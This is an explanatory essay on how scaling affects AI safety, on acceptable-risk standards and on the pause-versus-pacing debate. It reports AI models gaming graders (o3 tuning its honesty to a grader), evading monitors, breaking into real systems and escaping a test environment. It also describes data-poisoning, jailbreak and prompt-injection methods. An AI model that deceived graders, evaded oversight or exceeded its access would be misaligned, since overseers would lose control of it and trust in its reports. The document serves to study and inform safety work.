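| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refuses despite the jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
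| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Knows less that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such gains as progress on safety.

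A high score on ETHICS shows that a model can recognise wrongdoing, not that it will avoid it. The negative correlation for weapons knowledge is almost true by definition, since knowing biology is a capability. The negative correlations for jailbreaks are fairly weak, and they come from comparing models by different developers, so they may partly reflect how much safety training each developer did. These models are also old now. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor and refuses far more cybersecurity jailbreaks, so resistance doesn't have to fall as capability rises.

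Trends can also reverse. Early research found that larger models repeated common misconceptions more often, as FAR.AI noted in its 2024 post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* When Ren and colleagues later ran their tests, the more capable models did better on such questions, even before post-training.

Scale seems to help much less with predicting when an answer is likely to be wrong. If one model is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time, and its successor is always 99% confident and right 89% of the time, the successor makes fewer mistakes but is just as overconfident. Ren and colleagues found that a measure of this gap between confidence and accuracy had only a 20% correlation with accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it also depends on how often the model is right. A developer who reported only the Brier score could easily mistake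 an increase in accuracy for a reduction in overconfidence.

More capable models may also help make weaker ones safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. That is encouraging for developers who want to test a remedy on a small model before training a larger one. But the agents could measure their progress because all ten failures had public benchmarks, and nobody can build a benchmark for a failure that hasn't been discovered.

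### Size is a weak defence against attackers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models did a simple task, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and the attacks added a short string of text to make them answer wrongly.

Without special training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest of the same family. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite being more than 50 times larger. FAR.AI's earlier post reported that random differences between training runs could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

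Adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model and trains it on its mistakes, worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but used more computing power overall because each example takes more computation to process. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to a little earlier, but no model of any size resisted it reliably when the text was at the beginning.

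The researchers then found that when both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size they compared. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of adversarial training means an attack needs 1.5 times as much computing power. After ten doublings, the attack needs about 58 times as much, but an attacker who has also doubled ten times has 1,024 times the original amount, or almost 18 times what they need.

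The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. They are extrapolating a long way, from models far smaller than today's frontier models. The attackers in the main tests could also see the model's weights and design a separate attack for each text, while the defenders had only adversarial training, with no outside classifier or account bans.

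Evidence from real products also suggests that effort matters more than size. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the same model was far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, a difference that its size can't explain.

### Giving a model more time to reason

Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to attacks, without training the models against those attacks. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. As it reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

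Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An attacking model could usually reword a request within a few attempts so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and extra reasoning doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule should mean. Longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules, but Zaremba and colleagues note that the model must also know those rules and be able to tell instructions from data, two requirements their study didn't address.

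They also had 40 people try to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level was in use. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs mainly helps a company that monitors for them.

Later studies found that whether longer reasoning makes models more robust depends on the conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that smaller open-weight models can benefit too, but that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust if the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reported that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already hard to attack, and that model size doesn't explain this. Longer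 reasoning therefore looks like a useful addition to adversarial training but a poor substitute for it.

### The same 250 documents

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which helps both developers training them to resist attacks and anyone trying to teach them something bad. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training text, hoping to give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger.

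Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning may therefore get easier as models grow, because a developer who collects more text gives an attacker more places to plant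 the same few documents.

Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This doesn't show that 250 documents on the web could make a frontier model help with weapons. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers filter the training text and train the models much further after pretraining. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. But the older sleeper-agent experiments showed that such behaviour could survive standard safety training, so developers shouldn't count on later training to remove it.

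### Fewer errors, but less consistent ones

Scale can also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that is wrong in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time is more like an unreliable machine. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

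Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 mg and each model gives two answers, each half the time.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 110 or 130 mg | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
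| Larger | 95 or 115 mg | 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |

The larger model is better in every way that matters to the patient, yet its errors are more incoherent. They are also easier to reduce, because averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth. This lowers the larger model's error to 35, but the smaller model's only to 410. However, an agent can't average actions such as bank transfers or database deletions.

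Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the only explanation. The result is consistent with the finding about reasoning and attacks, because deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence.

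As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages a random tenth of its attempts at every task and does the rest perfectly. If success scores 1 and sabotage scores 0, its average is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Because variance makes up 90% of the total, its errors would count as 90% incoherent even though every one was deliberate. Hägele and colleagues themselves say their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

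### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

Scaling up reinforcement learning could make some bad behaviour more systematic. In the tests on o3, a later version adjusted its honesty to the grader's supposed preferences much more than an early version did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as predicting what will be rewarded.

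A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose that every round of training in which a strategy earns a reward increases its weight by about 1%. After $k$ such rounds, a strategy that started with weight $w_0$ has weight

$$w = w_0\, e^{0.01k}.$$

For each kind of task, the model starts with a narrow trick that works only on that kind and has a weight of 0.01. It also starts with a general strategy of looking for whatever the grader rewards, which has a weight of 0.0001. The developer runs 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task.

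| Kinds of task | Rounds that reward each trick | Rounds that reward the general strategy | Which is ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | The general strategy, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | The general strategy, by 81 to 1 |

The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

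Trying to help the user is also a general strategy, and varied training should favour it as much as reward-seeking when the graders reward the right things. Reward-seeking gains an advantage on tasks where they don't. Suppose a tenth of the tasks reward only cheating, and honest work and reward-seeking do equally well on the rest. In the simple model, reward-seeking gains on honesty by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 rounds and about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds. The same share of bad tasks could therefore do little harm in a short training run but determine the outcome of a long one.

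Real training is more complicated, because developers repair tasks as they go and a faulty task often still gives honest work some reward. Apollo Research and its collaborators checked their framework on several training setups, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary frontier training still comes mainly from one run of o3. If they are right, a developer who scales up reinforcement learning has to keep reducing the share of faulty tasks to prevent reward-seeking from growing.

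### What scaling solves, leaves and creates

Scaling tends to solve problems that come from a model knowing or understanding too little, such as repeating a common misconception or misreading a simple request. The next model will probably handle these better even if nobody works on them, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse.

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning persist because attackers keep looking for remaining weaknesses. Larger models learn more from each example of an attack, but the developer still has to find the attacks and train the model on them. Overconfidence also seems to need separate work.

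The problems that scaling creates come mostly from the same abilities that make the models useful. A model that can plan and carry out a long task can do more damage before anyone steps in. Some of these failures don't appear in weaker models, which is one argument for studying safety on frontier models. Oversight is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

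## How safe is safe enough for broad use?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories limit how likely a disaster may be. The leading developers' safety frameworks and the new American state laws set no such limit for language models. Some of the regulators' methods would work well for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but they are much harder to apply to rare catastrophes.

### What other industries accept

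Aviation regulators based their safety target on the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided this rate equally among them. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore expects each such failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

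Nobody could directly test for a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, since by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate the rate for the combination. If three independent systems each fail in one flight hour out of a thousand, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The engineers then have to check that the systems are independent, because a single fire could destroy all three.

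Nuclear regulators make similar calculations. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 95 reactors in the country, that allows roughly one damaged core a century.

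British employers have to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a miner's death, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. For a single industrial site, it sets the limit at a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

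Medicine has no fixed limit on harm, because the acceptable amount depends on the benefit. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, left the US market in 1999 after causing about one extra case of bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants. The virus rarely killed American children, but it killed hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where the same risk could have been worth taking. The makers of two later vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk of that size.

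### What carries over to language models

The duty to take reasonable precautions carries over most easily to language models, because applying it doesn't require knowing the total risk. The cheapest of Anthropic's classifier systems adds about 1% to running costs and flags about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A developer whose model could help with biological weapons would find it hard to argue that such a precaution costs too much.

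A numerical safety limit works best when the failure rate is stable, and language models' failure rates aren't. A single model's rate of misbehaviour can drift while it is in use, and people keep finding new things to do with these models. Engineers also can't calculate a model's overall failure rate by splitting it into independent parts and multiplying their rates. Even separate safeguards may fail together, since a prompt that fools the main model may also fool a classifier built from a similar model.

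Aviation has the same difficulty with ordinary software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets no failure rate for a program. The worse a failure would be, the more thoroughly developers have to specify, review and test the program, and they must trace the code back to written requirements. They couldn't trace a language model's weights this way, because nobody wrote any particular weight to meet a requirement.

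Attackers are a further problem because they look for the weakest point. The one-in-a-billion target covers aircraft failures, not hijackings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with attackers by describing the force that a plant must be able to repel. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does something similar for chemical and biological weapons. Its first threshold concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its next concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Testers then know what kind of attacker to imitate, though the limits of testing remain.

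The same model can also cause harms of very different sizes. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, argue that the safety bar should depend on what a model can do, whatever its owner uses it for. They compare it to a drone built for family photographs that could also carry a heavy load. This makes sense for misuse, since a thief or a customer with a jailbreak can put the model to another use, but it makes less sense for accidental errors. A model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous needs protection even if its owner only uses it to write birthday poems, but its errors in those poems are no more harmful than any other model's.

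### A wrong date and a deadly attack

A simple estimate of the harm to expect in a year is

$$\text{uses per year} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{harm per failure}.$$

The earlier assumption of 24 billion ChatGPT requests a week comes to about 1.25 trillion a year. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a wrong date, which wastes £1 worth of the user's time. The expected harm is

$$1.25 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{-4} \times \text{£}1 = \text{£}125\text{ million}.$$

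That is about 10p per user, probably far less than the service is worth to them. Now suppose that one request in a trillion leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people:

$$1.25 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{-12} \times 10{,}000 = 12{,}500\text{ deaths}.$$

The second failure is 100 million times rarer than the first, but no regulator would accept it. Reducing expected deaths to one a year would require a failure rate of one in 12.5 quadrillion requests. Confirming that rate by counting failures would take about 30,000 years of use without a failure.

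Requests are a poor unit for deliberate attacks, however, because hardly anyone wants to commit one. It makes more sense to count the people who try. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously try to use the model for such an attack, that 1% of them get the help they need, and that this help makes the difference between failure and success in 1% of those cases. The expected number of attacks is

$$100 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\text{ a year},$$

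or one a century, with an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. This is 50 times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for a single industrial site. The model would meet that limit if its safeguards held against all but one in 5,000 of these attackers.

But these inputs are guesses. If each of the three could be ten times higher or lower, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100,000 a year. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of pump fails, but there is no comparable record of how often a chatbot's help turns a failed biological attack into a successful one.

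### What the developers require of themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds. Their frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, such as one that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold by creating a new kind of threat, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

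Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The current version adds lower levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

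| Company | Standard for release | How rivals' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely; expects to meet this itself but gives no guarantee | Can help justify going ahead; if they play a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but must announce this, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
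| Google DeepMind | The remaining risk must be "acceptable", with a safety case for models at a critical level | If similar public models have few safeguards, a release probably adds little risk of misuse |

AI developers use words such as "strong", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" instead of a number like aviation's one in a billion. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

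The release of GPT-6 Astra showed how much depends on judgement. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 18, 2026, when Astra looked likely to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

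OpenAI had evidence for its decision. It reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough. It didn't give a limit for acceptable risk, so outsiders can question the evidence but can't check the conclusion against a limit.

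The clauses about rivals have a sensible motive, since strict safeguards on one model may mainly inconvenience honest users if criminals can get the same help from a poorly protected one. But every company can use this argument. Suppose one careless release creates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and five other companies each add 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they double the risk. The argument also fails for a model's own mistakes and misalignment, since a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose is just as harmful when other chatbots give wrong advice too. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, because it considers other public models when it judges safeguards against misuse but not when it judges safeguards against misalignment.

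According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy set out the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. It now presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if its rivals all take strong precautions and it needs to delay to match them.

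### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this law and the EU's code of practice, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI undertakes to keep the risk within "acceptable levels" but gives no maximum probability for such an incident. By contrast, the Health and Safety Executive's limit for an industrial site sets a maximum frequency for accidents that cause 50 deaths.

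New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban.

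Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of the three laws sets a numerical limit on risk. They can still help, since a company that must follow its published framework can't quietly ignore it. But this requirement also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" if the company hasn't defined the word.

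### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer that can't measure a failure rate can still present a safety case. British offshore oil companies have had to present safety cases since the early 1990s, a requirement that followed the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The company has to argue that its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

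The payments assistant, for example, may pay up to £200 to a saved account without asking. Its developer might claim that no malicious email can cost the user more than £200 without the user's approval. The argument is that every payment goes through a program that enforces the limit, and the evidence is the program's code and test results. A critic could ask what happens if ten emails trigger ten payments of £200. The developer would have to add a daily limit or make a weaker claim. Writing the argument down makes this kind of mistake easier to find.

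For more dangerous systems, Janků and colleagues describe four arguments, each needed once the one before it no longer holds. The first is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, the second is that controls would stop it, and the third is that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. In cybersecurity, the first argument no longer holds for Astra, so OpenAI relies on controls and on evidence that the model is well aligned. Much of the evidence for these two arguments comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests, so one hidden flaw could undermine both.

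Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making releases depend on safety cases, mainly because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make controversial judgement calls under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue, and might favour some companies over others. Dangerous models would then be released anyway, with the auditors' approval. Even a perfect test of whether a release would cause direct harm wouldn't be enough for Westover, because someone could steal a model or the methods behind it before release. Westover wants governments to restrict AI research now, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

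Supporters of safety cases can reply that an imperfect argument outsiders can examine is better than a company's private confidence. For example, a safety case for the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems would have had to state the assumption that the models had no internet access. An auditor could have checked that assumption and found the configuration error before the models attacked anyone.

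Outside assessors are beginning to get the access they would need. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic promises an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and its public version leaves out important information. It also promises a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. But the reviewers can only publish their criticisms, and Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

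Westover, who doesn't oppose risk assessment in general, is right that a persuasive document shouldn't be enough to release a dangerously capable model. A safety case can still expose a false assumption, even if it can't establish that a model is safe. A sensible rule would make a good safety case necessary for release but not sufficient. This rule would require auditors who can refuse permission and whose income doesn't depend on granting it.

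### Which uses could pass today?

For limited, reversible harms, a reasonable standard would be that the benefits clearly exceed the measured harm and that the developer has taken every precaution that isn't grossly expensive for what it prevents. Where many people could die, the developer should also have to show that the risk is below a stated limit, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 50 or more people.

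Drafting, translation, tutoring and programming with human review could meet the first standard now, because most failures do little harm and users can often catch them. A chatbot that copies voting deadlines from an official table could meet it too, but one that gets them wrong a third of the time should not pass.

A medical chatbot is plausibly safe enough for broad use if a nurse reads every draft. Unsupervised advice about possible emergencies is not yet safe enough, because the evidence that it helps users is too weak. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots didn't help. The obvious next step is to repeat that trial with current models, as a drug company would test a new drug.

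The payments assistant could pass if ordinary software enforced a daily limit, which would cap the loss. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can freely send money, delete files or share private data could not pass, because persistent attackers still get past its defenses.

The developer of a closed model with dangerous biological or hacking skills could meet the duty to take reasonable precautions by using the best available classifiers and reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted users. The developer could not meet the stricter standard for mass casualties, because nobody can estimate the risk well enough to show that it is below the limit. Releasing the model's weights would breach even the duty to take reasonable precautions, since anyone who downloaded the model could remove most of the safeguards.

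The hardest case is a model that does most of its developer's research with little supervision. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that stage make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. No developer has yet shown how to make that argument convincingly.

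## Should safety problems be solved before models become more capable?

The answer depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and on whether less careful developers would wait too. People on opposite sides of the debate often agree on this but estimate both factors differently.

The dispute is mainly about catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack or the loss of control over a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Everyday mistakes are rarely a reason to stop training. If a model gives wrong voting deadlines, for example, its developer can keep voters from using it while training the next one.

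### Calls to stop first

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, but no leading developer stopped.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised in October 2025, calls for a narrower but potentially much longer restriction. It would ban developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Developers could still improve models that fall short of superintelligence.

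Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known argument for stopping work on more capable models in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail and fixing them. But if a superhuman system has the wrong goals, its first serious failure could kill everyone. Researchers can only practise on systems too weak to take over, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a global ban on this work, including research into better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available.

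One objection is that each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, so developers can correct their methods as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even a small increase in capability may enable a model to escape its developer's control. Good behaviour before that point is weak evidence about behaviour after it, because a model with bad goals would also have reason to behave well while it was too weak to escape. The experiments on o3 make this worry more concrete, since the model kept its promises more often when it believed a grader rewarded honesty. However, they don't show that current models are behaving well only until they can escape, and early failures such as the Claude break-ins give developers useful warnings.

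The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would support resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

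### Learning from models in use

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and applying the lessons to the next one. In April 2025, for example, it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release, but users complained within days and OpenAI withdrew it.

Iterative deployment works when people notice a failure and can undo it, so it is a poor way to learn about biological attacks. The case for it also supports using models rather than training more capable ones. OpenAI could have spent years learning from the models it already had, so someone could fully accept that case and still want to stop scaling up training.

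The argument for continuing to train has to be that researchers can't learn enough from weaker models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this case about the past. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight, and believes developers could greatly reduce the risk by using an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

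The research record partly supports this. Researchers studied how models recognize tests, break promises to please a grader and break into systems during evaluations, using models that did not exist in 2023. But they could already study jailbreaks and weak refusal training in Llama 2, a 2023 model. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted auditors and rules, which take time to set up however capable the models are. More than three years later, outside assessors were only starting to work inside the leading companies.

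Another problem with Amodei's argument is that a developer could repeat it every year. Today's models may look like bacteria beside those of 2029, but if that were a reason to continue, developers would never have to stop. Amodei answers that current models already show the failures that matter. If so, researchers should have plenty to study without a stronger model. For example, Anthropic still doesn't know how far Claude Mythos 5 really believed that the companies it broke into were simulated.

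In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) proposes moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then pausing before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and perhaps use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once they have found the easier improvements.

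Westover compares waiting until the last moment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Bostrom's plan also requires a company to hold back its most valuable product just when its rivals are closest, and to keep that product contained while studying it. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

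### Slowing down in step with safety

Pacing, a middle option between stopping and carrying on, means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Amodei came to favour it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet. The proposal starts with placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries.

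In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He also claims that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland objects that the effect would be too small, since his group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) make a stricter proposal, which would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities. They estimate that this would gain about a year, which they think is probably not enough either.

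Another objection concerns who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but a weaker objection to Amodei's proposals for legislation, which would let outsiders check the company's work.

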